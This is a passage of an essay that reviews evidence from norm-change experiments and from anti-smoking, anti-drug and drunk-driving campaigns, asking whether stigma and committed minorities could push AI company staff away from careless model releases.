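Unlike a poster, a determined colleague can argue back and return the next day. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many such people it takes to overturn an established habit. Baronchelli, a co-author, later applied the experiment's 25% figure to AI.

The experimenters recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't, and each saw only what the two of them had typed. Every group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters then added confederates who always typed a different name, even if they lost money.

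The new name failed in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, the largest of these minorities being 21%. On average, only 6% of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most people switched. In one comparison, adding a single confederate turned failure into success.

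Each participant was trying to guess what the next partner would type, so once enough recent partners had typed the new name, it became the better guess, whether or not the participant believed in it. In the team's model, the tipping point therefore rises with the number of past encounters people take into account, but it stays well below half of the group. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value.

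This is good evidence that a committed minority can overturn a habit when people mainly want to match one another, but much weaker evidence about AI releases. Any name for a face works as well as another once everybody uses it, whereas an engineer who starts refusing untested releases may lose a bonus or annoy her manager even if her colleagues join her. The team modeled people who were biased toward the old habit and found that the required minority grew only slightly, but it did not test this on real participants. A committed minority could also spread a careless habit. Centola and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese government pays people to join online discussions anonymously and shift their tone.

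*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (2021) reports a large laboratory experiment with a more realistic dilemma. Participants' preferences gradually changed until the established norm harmed the group, and each person had to weigh the gain from abandoning it against a penalty for nonconformity. In 96% of cases, a threshold model of the kind Granovetter devised for riots correctly predicted whether a group would change. Many groups kept the harmful norm, and this happened even when participants set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.

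Giving everyone a common understanding of the benefits of change helped most groups abandon the existing norm. The people who changed first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than others. Both findings fit the idea that a staff poll could break a silence at an AI company if someone there is willing to act on the results. However, the laboratory penalties were part of a game, and participants did not risk their careers.

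### Students whom other students watch

*Changing climates of conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2016) tested whether people who attract more attention than others in their group can change a norm in a real community. The researchers mapped the social networks of 56 American schools with 24,191 students in total. They then randomly chose which schools would run a programme against bullying and other conflict, and in those schools they randomly chose a "seed group" of 20 to 32 students to lead it.

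A research assistant met each seed group every other week and helped its members identify common kinds of conflict at their school. CNN (2016) reported that the students wrote slogans about those behaviours and put them on posters beside their own photographs, so that schoolmates would connect the message with a person they knew. They also handed out orange wristbands.

The team first reported that the programme had cut disciplinary reports of conflict by 30%. In a 2018 *Correction*, it reduced the figure to 25%, mainly because it had divided a statistically adjusted effect by an unadjusted average for the comparison schools. It also noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily produce a difference of that size. More interestingly, the programme worked better where the seed group happened to include more of the students who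 got the most attention from others. These students' contacts also came to see conflict as less normal. Because the team had drawn the seed groups by lot, groups with more popular students were not concentrated in schools that were already improving.

The schools resemble companies more than an online naming game does, although adolescents are an odd substitute for engineers. In both settings, people know one another, reputations last and a few individuals strongly influence how others behave. The result supports Baum's advice to work through researchers whom other researchers respect. However, the schools allowed the programme and gave participants time to meet. The managers of an AI company might welcome a staff campaign for careful testing in general, but they would have reason to obstruct one against next month's release. Students also had no financial stake in bullying, whereas AI staff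 may be paid for the work a campaign opposes.

### What a court ruling changed

Cooter's theory predicts that a law can change what people expect of one another without changing what they value. Researchers could test this in June 2015, when the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) ran one study before the ruling and another around it.

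The earlier study was a true experiment with more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some participants read that experts thought a ruling in favour of gay marriage was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought other Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, and expressed more support themselves.

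In the second study, Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months before and after the real decision. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* recounts that perceived support jumped immediately after the ruling among both liberals and conservatives. Participants' own opinions did not reliably change. Tankard suggested to the Association for Psychological Science that opinions are harder to shift because other beliefs, such as religious ones, hold them in place.

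The contrast between norms and attitudes is less clear than people often suggest, because it appeared in the study of the real ruling but not in the experiment. The real ruling also reached the whole country at once, so there was no unexposed group, and nobody can separate the effect of the court's authority from that of the weeks of news coverage. Attitudes may take longer to change than norms. A later study of American states, described in the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, found that anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves.

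This is encouraging for AI because it shows that a prominent decision by a respected institution can quickly change what people think others accept, and beliefs of this kind keep a silent majority from speaking up. But the participants were members of the public judging what other members of the public thought. They had nothing to gain or lose from the answer, and the researchers didn't measure behavior. A ruling against an AI developer might convince millions of people that society condemns careless releases without changing what the developer's engineers believe about one another.

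### Software developers and a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) came closest to studying the right people. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, publishes a code of ethics that it intends as a basis for decisions. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. They asked participants to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer and to choose what to do in 11 dilemmas, most of which came from questions programmers had posted online. The researchers told half the participants that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and showed them a short version of it. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

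The code made no significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an emissions test. Of the 105 professionals, 42 were willing to write test-evading software, including 43% of those who had seen the code and 38% of those who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 considered ethical behaviour probably or definitely important to success in an organisation.

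The trial could have missed a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a shift of ten percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Telling the control group about strong ethical standards may also have narrowed the gap. Still, the theory of conditional preferences would predict this result. A developer can learn from a code what a professional society thinks she should do, but not whether her colleagues follow it or would think less of her for ignoring it.

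The answers to a final question were more hopeful. Nineteen students but only one professional mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of those students had agreed to write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 students had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may choose better when they connect their own decisions with a notorious example. But students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with, and those who remembered the scandal may also have remembered what it cost the company.

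These participants worked in the right occupation, but the stakes were hypothetical. No manager was waiting for the software, and they could refuse it with one click. People probably present themselves as more principled in a questionnaire than they would be at work, which makes the 42 professionals' answers more worrying.

### Higher pay for work that others condemn

These experiments all hold the group fixed and test whether its members change, but stigma can also change who belongs to the group. *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2020) studied this with surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative wage data. In the wage data, jobs that people consider immoral pay more, but they may also differ from other jobs in other ways, such as being riskier or more demanding. The laboratory experiment removed those differences and still produced a premium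 for immoral work. The study also measured how strongly each person disliked acting immorally. Those who disliked it least were the most likely to end up doing the immoral work, and they were also relatively more attracted to jobs outside the laboratory that others consider immoral.

An economist would expect the premium, because employers have to pay more for unpleasant work of any kind. The sorting is more serious here than in a job that is merely dirty, because more harm may result if the people who least mind harming others take the jobs in which they can do it. The sums in the laboratory were tiny compared with an AI engineer's pay, and the participants had not spent years training for the work. Even so, their choice between money and scruples is closer to the one AI staff would face if their work were stigmatized than anything in the message trials.

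### Who would leave a stigmatised company

Suppose campaigners make a frontier developer disreputable. Its 100 engineers mind this to different degrees. One would stay for an extra $1,000 a year, another for $2,000, and so on up to $100,000. The company raises every salary by $60,000, so 60 engineers stay and 40 leave. If qualified people elsewhere vary in the same way, only those who would work there for an extra $60,000 or less will apply for the vacancies.

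Once the company fills the vacancies, it has as many engineers as before. The raise adds $6 million a year to its payroll, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But the average engineer now needs only about $30,500 to put up with the stigma, compared with $50,500 before the campaign.

Now suppose the engineers who mind the stigma most are also the most conscientious, and the 30 who would have wanted more than $70,000 are the ones who would object to releasing an untested model. Before the campaign, a review panel of three randomly chosen engineers would have included at least one objector about two times in three, but afterwards it would never include one. An outside observer who saw that the company had lost 40 people might conclude that the campaign was working.

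Losing far fewer people could matter if committed minorities work in companies as they did in the naming game. If 26 of the 100 engineers would never approve an untested release and kept pressing their colleagues to refuse too, their share would be slightly larger than the one that succeeded in the experiment. If six of them resigned in disgust and the company replaced them with people who didn't mind, the remaining 20% would fall within the range that failed. The tipping point in a real company could be quite different, but resignations by committed people would make it harder to reach.

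This reasoning assumes that people who mind the stigma more also tend to be more careful, but that link may be weak. One engineer might hate being unpopular but have no views on testing, while another might care enough about testing to put up with any amount of abuse because she thinks her replacement would be worse. If most conscientious engineers are like her, stigma will mainly drive out people who want to be liked. Schneider, Brun and Weber do not show whether the link holds, because they measured people's dislike of doing wrong, and stigma also penalises people who believe they are doing right.

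The supply of replacements matters too. If only 20 qualified people are available elsewhere, 12 of them will accept the raise, and the company will continue with 72 engineers. It will probably develop models more slowly, but with fewer people inside to object to them. Whether this makes the public safer depends on how much of the danger comes from the pace of development and how much from careless release decisions. Campaigners who want to stop AI development altogether may accept the loss of internal critics in exchange for delay, but that loss matters more to those who want careful releases.

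Sorting could help them if the disapproval fell only on companies that skip promised tests. Conscientious engineers could then move to a more careful rival and stay in the field. The rival would gain staff without paying higher wages to offset the stigma, while the reckless company would pay extra for people with fewer scruples. The reckless company's releases might become even more careless, however, so regulators and outside testers would have to raise the objections that its former employees used to raise.

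## Evaluations of anti-smoking campaigns

A television campaign reaches whoever is watching, so researchers cannot easily withhold it from half of the participants as they would in an experiment. They could in principle randomly assign cities to see the advertisements, but they rarely do. According to Slater in *Media Campaigns and Tobacco Control*, this is because buying airtime city by city would cost about as much as a national campaign, and youth culture changes so quickly that the advertisements would need remaking before the results were in. Most evaluators have instead used quasi-experiments, which compare places or periods with more and less exposure to a campaign. Their results are less certain than those of randomised trials, but they cover years of smoking by large populations.

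### Separating a campaign from taxes and trends

In 2000 and 2001, a Montana campaign with the slogan "Most of Us are Tobacco Free" ran in some counties but not others. Afterwards, 10% of teenagers in the campaign counties reported smoking for the first time, compared with 17% in areas without it, according to Tobacco in Australia's *Denormalising smoking*. The gap is encouraging, but teenagers in the two sets of counties may have differed before the campaign began.

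Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing changes in smoking rates between places. Suppose teenage smoking falls from 26% to 19% in a city where a campaign advertises heavily, and from 28% to 23% in a city where it hardly advertises. The first city's seven-point fall includes the effects of higher cigarette prices, school lessons and any existing trend. The second city had all of these too, so its five-point fall is an estimate of their effect without the campaign. The estimated effect of the campaign is the remaining two points.

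The estimate is wrong if something else changed in only one of the cities. If the first city's state also raised its cigarette tax, the tax might have caused the two points. Evaluators therefore record prices, incomes and spending on other anti-smoking programmes in each place, and adjust for them with a statistical model. They cannot adjust for changes they did not measure. For example, parents in the first city might have been turning against smoking faster for reasons unrelated to the campaign.

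A dose-response relationship makes such coincidences less likely. If smoking falls more in areas that get more advertising, any rival explanation has to vary across the country in the same way, and some do. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, point out that rural Americans smoke more than city dwellers. A campaign that reaches rural areas less often could therefore seem to work even if it had no effect.

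The method requires many places that differ in exposure and an outcome that researchers can count every year. Smoking campaigns meet both conditions, but a campaign aimed at the staff of a few frontier developers would meet neither, because the staff would all hear about it at about the same time and reckless releases are too rare to measure as a yearly rate.

### California's early gains

California raised its cigarette tax after a 1988 vote and began its media campaign in 1990. Slater reports that adult smoking in the state fell from 22.7% in 1989 to 18% in 1993, about twice as fast as nationally. The decline then stalled. The campaign may have persuaded the most receptive smokers in its first four years, or cuts in state funding may have weakened it. Annual spending on the programme varied between $54 million and $140.7 million over its first ten years, largely depending on support from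 the governor and the legislature.

Smoking started to fall again, but slowly. Roeseler and Burns's *The quarter that changed the world* gives a smoking rate of 13.8% for 2007. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the rate fell by about 1.2 percentage points a year until 1993 and by only 0.3 a year after that.

Comparing California with the whole country controls for trends that all states shared, such as growing knowledge of the health risks, but not for California's own tax rise, which came shortly before the advertisements. Some researchers tried to isolate the effect of the advertising by asking Californians whether they remembered it. Several of their studies found no clear evidence that people who remembered it smoked less, although another suggested that it had influenced smokers' decisions to quit.

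Roeseler and Burns argue that nobody should try to judge the parts of California's programme separately, because the state designed them to reinforce one another. That design is reasonable, but it means that California's record doesn't show how much of the decline came from changed norms. Roeseler, who worked for the programme, and Burns credit it with making lung cancer rates fall nearly four times as fast in California as in the rest of the country between 1988 and 2004. Lung cancer usually takes decades to develop, so some of that difference probably comes from habits that changed before the programme existed.

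The programme's work on bars is better evidence that norms and laws affect each other. The state used bar workers' testimony and visits to bar owners to build support for its smoke-free bar law before it took effect in 1998. At that point, only 17% of the owners and staff of stand-alone bars preferred a smoke-free workplace. By 2002, 51% did. There was no comparison group of bars without the law, and some opponents may have found other jobs, but a change this large in four years is hard to explain by turnover alone.

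A law against smoking in bars could plausibly change a norm. Before the law, a customer who lit a cigarette saw other people smoking, and anyone who complained was asking for a favour. Afterwards, smokers had to go outside, so people indoors saw less smoking and could point to a rule when they objected to it. Bar staff also experienced working without smoke, which an advertisement could not have given them. The law may also have affected young people. Freedman, Nelson and Feldman (2011), in *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010*, reviewed 27 studies and found that young adults who spent time around smokers were more likely to start. They also linked smoke-free policies to fewer young adults starting, although few studies had looked at this.

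### The national "truth" campaign

The "truth" campaign against tobacco companies started in Florida in 1998. The American Legacy Foundation, which tobacco companies and 46 states set up through a legal settlement, expanded it nationwide in February 2000. The foundation marketed "truth" as a youth brand, with T-shirts and stickers, and aimed it at the risk-taking teenagers who were most likely to smoke. Its best-known advertisement used 1,200 body bags to represent the number of Americans tobacco kills each day.

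Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship*, measured the campaign's effect with an annual spring survey of about 50,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12, who reported whether they had smoked in the past 30 days. They compared 1997 to 1999 with 2000 to 2002, using differences in exposure across the country's 210 television markets. The foundation bought much of its airtime on cable channels, which more households watched in some markets than in others, so exposure depended partly on how people received television, and not on campaigners choosing cities where smoking was already declining.

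The team measured exposure in gross rating points, the percentage of the target audience an advertisement reaches multiplied by the average number of times it reaches them. If 80% of teenagers in a market see an advertisement five times each, it earns 400 points, or an average of four viewings per teenager in the market. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, the team adjusted for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, local incomes and education, and the students' backgrounds.

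Smoking among the students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that it would have fallen to 19.6% without the "truth" campaign. On that estimate, the campaign accounted for 1.6 percentage points, or 22%, of the decline, and resulted in about 300,000 fewer young smokers in 2002. The timing is consistent with this, since the campaign seemed to have little effect in spring 2000, a few months after it started, and a clear effect by 2001. Additional advertising had less effect in markets that already had a lot of it.

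This is the best single piece of evidence that a campaign against an industry can reduce smoking nationally. But more than three quarters of the decline had other causes, and smoking had already begun to fall before "truth" went national.

The 2005 study surveyed different students each year, so it could not show whether the same teenager became less likely to start smoking after seeing more advertisements. *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation* (Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues, 2009) used yearly interviews from 1997 to 2004 with the same 8,904 people, who were 12 to 17 years old at the start. For every 10,000 rating points, or an average of 100 viewings per person, the risk of trying a first cigarette was 20% lower. Among 20-year-olds who had never smoked, 6.8% started, and the team estimated that 8.5% would have done so without the campaign. By this estimate,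 the campaign kept about 450,000 young people nationwide from trying smoking through 2004.

The 450,000 figure counts people the campaign kept from smoking a first cigarette by 2004. Many people who try a cigarette never become regular smokers, and some of those counted may have started later. The campaign therefore kept fewer than 450,000 people from becoming regular smokers, though nobody knows how many fewer.

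Slater is also concerned that the evaluators were close to the campaign. For example, one co-author of Davis and colleagues' study worked for the American Legacy Foundation, which ran "truth". The results may still be right, but evaluators make many choices about which factors to allow for, and people who hope for a particular answer may make them differently. Slater is reassured by a separate study of state-funded anti-smoking advertisements, which used the same student survey and also allowed for tobacco advertising and other tobacco policies. Students exposed to the state advertisements had 26% lower odds of being smokers.

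### Tests that found no effect

Davis and colleagues improved on a quasi-experiment by using random assignment. They surveyed about 35,000 students in seven communities, most of which had seen little of the "truth" campaign. They matched similar communities and chose at random which would receive extra advertising. In two of them, they raised the amount to the national average or slightly above. Students in those communities were only modestly more aware of the campaign than students elsewhere, and the study found no significant differences in smoking or in attitudes to it.

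Seven communities are too few to detect anything but a large effect, so this result does not refute the national studies. It does show how hard it is to expose people to a campaign. The second trial of campaigns about student drinking had a similar problem, since it did not change what students believed about their peers.

Davis and colleagues then compared individual students by how often they remembered seeing "truth". Among students who did not smoke at the start, those who often remembered seeing it had 25% lower odds of having become smokers two years later than those who hardly remembered it. But teenagers who already dislike cigarette companies may pay more attention to ads attacking them, and would have been unlikely to start smoking anyway. The team allowed for many such differences, including whether students had friends who smoked and liked taking risks. However, only 47% of students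 completed all three surveys, and the analysis could not make up for those who dropped out.

Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), who were not on the teams that evaluated "truth", looked for lasting effects in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*. They followed 7,502 people who had never smoked by about age 18. Those in markets with more "truth" and state advertising were no less likely to be smoking one or two years later. They suggest that the campaigns may have worked only for a short time or worked better on younger teenagers.

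Both explanations are plausible, but so are more mundane ones. Only 4.5% of the group started smoking, which makes differences hard to detect, and by the later years of the study many teenagers had moved from television to the internet. Still, a campaign that only delayed the first cigarette from age 16 to 19 could produce both the favourable results in the earlier studies and the unfavourable result in this one.

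### Florida after the money ran out

Budget cuts provide another kind of quasi-experiment. Florida's anti-tobacco programme started with $78 million. The legislature cut this to $38.7 million for 1999–2000, then to $7.1 million, and by 2003 only $1 million was left. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) used eight telephone surveys, each of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17, to compare smoking before and after the state stopped advertising.

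By the end of the campaign's first year, 96% of the young people knew of it and 93% could describe at least one of its advertisements. The proportion who smoked fell by 31% between September 1998 and May 2001. This is a relative change, which would take a smoking rate of 20%, for example, to just under 14%.

Smoking continued to fall after the advertisements stopped, dropping another 15% by 2004, when 64% of respondents could still describe the campaign. Between 2004 and 2006, it rose by 21% among those aged 16 or over. The increase among all respondents was 7%, which could easily have been chance.

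Dietz and colleagues attribute the delay to the ages of the people they surveyed. Someone who was 13 when the campaign ended in 2001 was 16 in 2004 and may still have been influenced by it. By the end of 2006, that person was an adult and no longer in the surveyed age group, which now included younger teenagers who had seen little of the campaign. If this is right, the campaign changed one group of teenagers for years but did not create a norm that they passed on to the next group.

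The evidence for the rebound is thin, though. Dietz and colleagues had no comparison state, so something else that affected Florida's teenagers after 2004 could have caused the rebound. The rise among older teenagers also only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase.

In April 2025 the federal government began a larger version of the same experiment by dismissing nearly all the staff of the smoking office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This halted the office's "Tips from Former Smokers" campaign, according to the American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control* (2026). Adult smoking still fell from 9.9% in 2024 (Agaku, 2026) to a preliminary 9.1% in 2025. Florida's experience suggests that any rebound could take several years to appear. Evaluators will also find it harder to detect, because the whole country lost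 the campaign at once.

### A cigarette maker's advice to teenagers

From 1998 to 2002, the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". Its advertisements showed wholesome teenagers explaining why they had decided not to smoke, and did not criticise the industry. Among students in Davis and colleagues' survey who neither smoked nor intended to start soon, those who remembered this campaign often had 76% higher odds of later intending to smoke soon than those who hardly remembered it. In the same comparison for "truth", the odds were 52% lower.

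Slater thinks this contrast makes the "truth" results more credible. If teenagers who disliked smoking simply remembered anti-smoking advertisements better, both campaigns should have looked effective. That reasoning is reasonable, but different teenagers may have noticed the two campaigns. Slater also describes a study of television markets, which is more persuasive because it did not rely on memory. It found no sign that the tobacco industry's youth advertisements reduced smoking. Students in grades 10 to 12 were more likely to smoke if they lived in markets with more of these advertisements.

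One possible explanation is that the advertisements presented smoking as attractive and only for adults, which would appeal to teenagers who want to seem older. Another tobacco company used the slogan "Tobacco Is Whacko If You're a Teen", which could suggest that smoking is fine for adults. Whether or not the companies intended this, they had no commercial reason to make smoking itself unacceptable.

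The evidence of harm is mixed, however. In Davis and colleagues' survey, remembering "Think. Don't Smoke" was not associated with starting to smoke or with any of the other four measures of willingness to smoke. Students who had never smoked and were not open to it became somewhat more disapproving of smoking if they remembered the campaign often. The campaign seems to have reinforced the views of teenagers who were already against smoking without helping the others. An AI company's advertisements about its own commitment to safety could have the same weakness, so a campaigner should not count them as part of a norm against reckless deployment.

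### The anti-drug campaign

A campaign can also fail when its sponsor sincerely wants it to work. Between 1998 and 2004, Congress gave the White House drug policy office more than $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by GAO, the federal government's audit office. The money paid for television, radio and print advertisements aimed at people aged 9 to 18 and their parents.

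The drug policy office knew that it could not judge from national trends whether the campaign worked. Surveys in 1999 and 2000 showed that marijuana use among young people was level or falling, but they included no questions about the advertisements. The government therefore paid the research company Westat $42.7 million for a separate evaluation, with the University of Pennsylvania as a partner. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports that interviewers questioned young people at home in four rounds between September 1999 and June 2004, with 8,117 in the first round and 5,126 in the last. The evaluators compared respondents who had seen more of the advertisements with those who had seen fewer. They first matched respondents who were about equally likely to see the advertisements, to avoid comparing keen television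 viewers with people who rarely watched.

Westat found no sign that the federal antidrug media campaign reduced marijuana use. In one round of interviews, young people who had not used marijuana before were more likely to start if they had seen more of the advertisements. Over the whole period, the same was true of girls and of those aged 12½ to 13, according to a GAO report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*. GAO's social scientists examined Westat's methods and judged the findings credible.

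In their final report, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, the evaluators suggested that the campaign may have gone wrong because its advertisements led young people to believe that more of their peers used marijuana. A 13-year-old who keeps seeing expensive warnings about a drug can reasonably conclude that many people her age take it. The campaign would then have strengthened the injunctive norm against marijuana but weakened the descriptive one, and the second effect could have outweighed the first.

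This boomerang effect is possible but not proven. The evaluators had no interviews from before the campaign and did not assign exposure at random, and examining many subgroups will produce some unfavourable results by chance. The lack of any benefit is much better established. Yet Youth Today reported that the drug policy office began to cite falling national drug use as evidence of success once it became clear that the evaluation would not find a benefit. Evaluations use comparison groups to avoid crediting a campaign with a decline that would have happened anyway, and the same mistake is easy to make whenever smoking falls nationally.

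The suggested mechanism also applies to AI. If campaigners publicise every model released without a safety report, they may persuade engineers that releasing models this way is wrong, but also that everybody does it. They could reduce this risk by giving equal prominence to companies that finished their tests.

### Sixty papers on blaming the industry

In 2012 three researchers published a review of 60 papers about industry denormalization. They concluded that a "robust body of evidence" showed that denormalization reduced smoking among young people and encouraged smokers to think of quitting, and that more exposure had larger effects. The papers mostly support these conclusions, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 60 papers.

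The evaluations cover 56 separate studies, many of which share data. Fourteen used the American Legacy Foundation's surveys. The foundation also funded 12 of the 17 evaluations of the national "truth" campaign, and three of the others did not disclose their funding. All the studies relied on self-reported smoking or intentions. California's programme, the first to attack the tobacco industry on a large scale, is missing because no one could separate its attacks on the industry from the rest of the programme.

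Two thirds of the studies were cross-sectional, meaning they questioned each person only once. These studies repeatedly found that people who distrust tobacco companies smoke less. Distrust may put people off smoking, but smokers also have a reason to think well of the companies whose products they buy, and people who quit may become more critical afterwards. In a study that followed smokers in four countries, those who distrusted the industry more at the start were no more likely to have quit by the next survey, but those whose distrust had grown in the meantime were, as one would expect if quitting changes opinions at least as much as opinions lead to quitting.

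None of the three randomised trials in the review found that advertisements about the tobacco industry's manipulation made teenagers less willing to smoke. In one of them, other advertisements showing smokers' lives going badly did have an effect. The reviewers argue that a few viewings in a classroom are no substitute for a campaign lasting years. Slater adds that a classroom trial leaves out the conversations teenagers have about an advertisement, and that each trial tests particular advertisements rather than a whole strategy. In one trial, only 34% of participants could identify the message about the industry.

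These are fair points, but accepting them means discounting the most rigorous tests of the theory. The reviewers also treat tobacco companies' aggressive reactions as a sign that industry denormalization works, but companies might react just as strongly to an insult without losing customers. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the reviewers draw. Large, long campaigns that attacked the industry probably reduced youth smoking, but it is unclear whether they worked because they attacked the industry.

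### Measuring support for smoking restrictions

None of these evaluations measured norms across the whole country over several decades. The UC San Diego team that reported growing support for smoking restrictions, led by David Strong, designed a scale to do this and called it "Willingness to Restrict Smoking". They built it from the same 1.5 million people's answers about whether smoking should be allowed in hospitals, workplaces, restaurants, bars, casinos and other places. The scale gave consistent results even though the questions changed over the years. Support was always strongest for restrictions in hospitals and playgrounds, and rose most clearly for those in indoor public places.

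States with more support for restrictions had lower smoking rates. The researchers say this supports the strategy of reducing smoking by changing norms. The link is unsurprising, but at least three different processes could produce it.

Disapproval may lead people to smoke less, as denormalization campaigns assume. A low smoking rate may also raise support for smoking restrictions by itself, because smokers favour them less than non-smokers do. Suppose 90% of non-smokers and 50% of smokers favour a ban in restaurants. Total support is then 80% in a state where 25% of people smoke and 86% in a state where 10% smoke, even though opinion within each group is the same in both states.

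Laws and taxes can also affect both smoking and support for restrictions. Banning smoking in bars makes smoking less convenient, which may lead some people to quit, and it gives everyone a chance to get used to smoke-free bars, as California's bar staff did. In a state with a growing number of university graduates, smoking might fall and support for restrictions might rise without any campaign.

Researchers could better separate these possibilities by looking at changes within each state. If support among non-smokers rose first, and smoking then fell before any new tax or law took effect, the case for norms would be much stronger. Even then, the scale measures only what people themselves want, whereas a social norm depends on what they think others do and expect. Even a large majority in favour of smoke-free bars could stay silent if its members wrongly believed that most others disagreed,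 which is known as pluralistic ignorance.

### What the successful campaigns had in common

The California, Florida and national "truth" campaigns were well funded, though their budgets were small compared with the $8.24 billion that American tobacco companies spent on advertising and promotion in 1999. Money seems necessary for a national media campaign but is clearly not sufficient, since the anti-drug campaign had more than any of them and achieved nothing measurable. Money buys repetition, and almost every teenager in Florida knew the state's campaign, whereas the extra advertising in the communities Davis and colleagues studied barely raised awareness of "truth".

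The successful campaigns also lasted for years. The national campaign had little effect in its first few months, and Florida's teenagers may have again become more likely to smoke, but only after a new group had grown up without the advertisements. A short burst of outrage over one AI release would not provide such sustained messaging. Engineers regularly join and leave the industry, and new recruits will not know what their predecessors found unacceptable unless someone keeps telling them.

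All three campaigns attacked tobacco companies, which let them condemn smoking without shaming teenagers who smoked. Of the features they shared, this one has the least evidence behind it. Massachusetts used advertisements about the harm smoking had done to real people, and younger adolescents who had seen its television campaign were about half as likely to become regular smokers. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) likewise found lower odds of starting among young people who had seen more of a federal campaign about the effects of smoking on their health. Blaming companies may work well with rebellious teenagers, who dislike being manipulated, but that is no reason to expect it to work on the companies' own employees, whom none of these campaigns tried to persuade. Legal and political pressure has also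 kept attacks on companies out of several campaigns.

Finally, the successful campaigns ran alongside higher prices and laws that limited where people could smoke. California deliberately pursued those laws. Florida had to keep paying for advertising to reach each new group of 12-year-olds, whereas a ban on smoking in bars also covers later generations of customers. A law requiring a safety report with every new AI model would similarly bind companies founded after the campaign for it had ended.

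## What crash statistics show about the decline of drunk driving

Research on drunk driving has a firmer basis than evaluations of smoking campaigns, which mostly rely on what people say about their own habits. The federal government records every fatal crash in the United States, along with a measured or estimated blood alcohol level for each driver. Analysts have used these records to estimate how much of the decline came from new laws and how much from an ageing population. The effect of changed norms is much harder to estimate, because the records don't show whether a driver's friends would have objected.

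### How the two campaigns worked

Before the Second World War, most Americans who drank in public did so in city bars and could take public transport home. As the suburbs grew in the 1950s, more people drove home after drinking, according to the historian Lerner's *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*. In 1980 Candy Lightner founded MADD after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. He had already been arrested four times for driving while intoxicated, most recently two days before. Lerner's *Drunken Driving Is a Persistent Problem but There May Be a Technological Solution* reports that a police officer told Lightner she would be lucky if the driver went to jail at all.

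MADD's volunteers supported bereaved families and sat in courtrooms to monitor how judges treated drunk drivers. As MADD and similar groups grew, the number of drunk driving bills in state legislatures rose fivefold, according to Voas and Fell (2011), in *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems*. Almost nobody opposed MADD. The Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem*, which summarises a 1988 article by the sociologist Reinarman, attributes this partly to MADD blaming individual drivers rather than the alcohol industry. Television networks could therefore support it without upsetting their advertisers, and alcohol producers came to support it too. A campaign against careless AI developers would face more opposition at the start, because it would condemn the companies with the most money to oppose it.

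By the mid-1980s, progress against drunk driving had stalled. Jay Winsten, who led Harvard's designated driver campaign, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Life of the party* that the public had heard the message and agreed with it, but many people didn't want to give up drinking with their friends. Someone who had driven to a party could stay sober and seem unsociable, or drink and break a rule he believed in. The designated driver, an idea Winsten borrowed from Scandinavia, gave the driver an excuse his friends would accept for refusing a beer, and let the rest of them drink.

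Focus groups convinced Winsten's team that the sober driver had to seem part of the fun, so the team adopted the slogan "the designated driver is the life of the party". Producers wrote the idea into more than 160 episodes of popular series, including *Cheers* and *The Cosby Show*, and bars offered designated drivers free soft drinks. Winsten said the message made it legitimate not to drink and created pressure to conform. Similarly, an engineer who objects to a release may find more support if she can propose an alternative to cancelling it, such as giving the model to a small group of testers first.

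### A number for drunkenness

New York passed the first American law against drunk driving in 1910. For decades afterwards, such laws prohibited driving "while intoxicated" or "under the influence", and police officers had to describe the driver's behavior in court. A jury that heard about slurred speech and an unsteady walk could easily wonder whether the driver was just tired.

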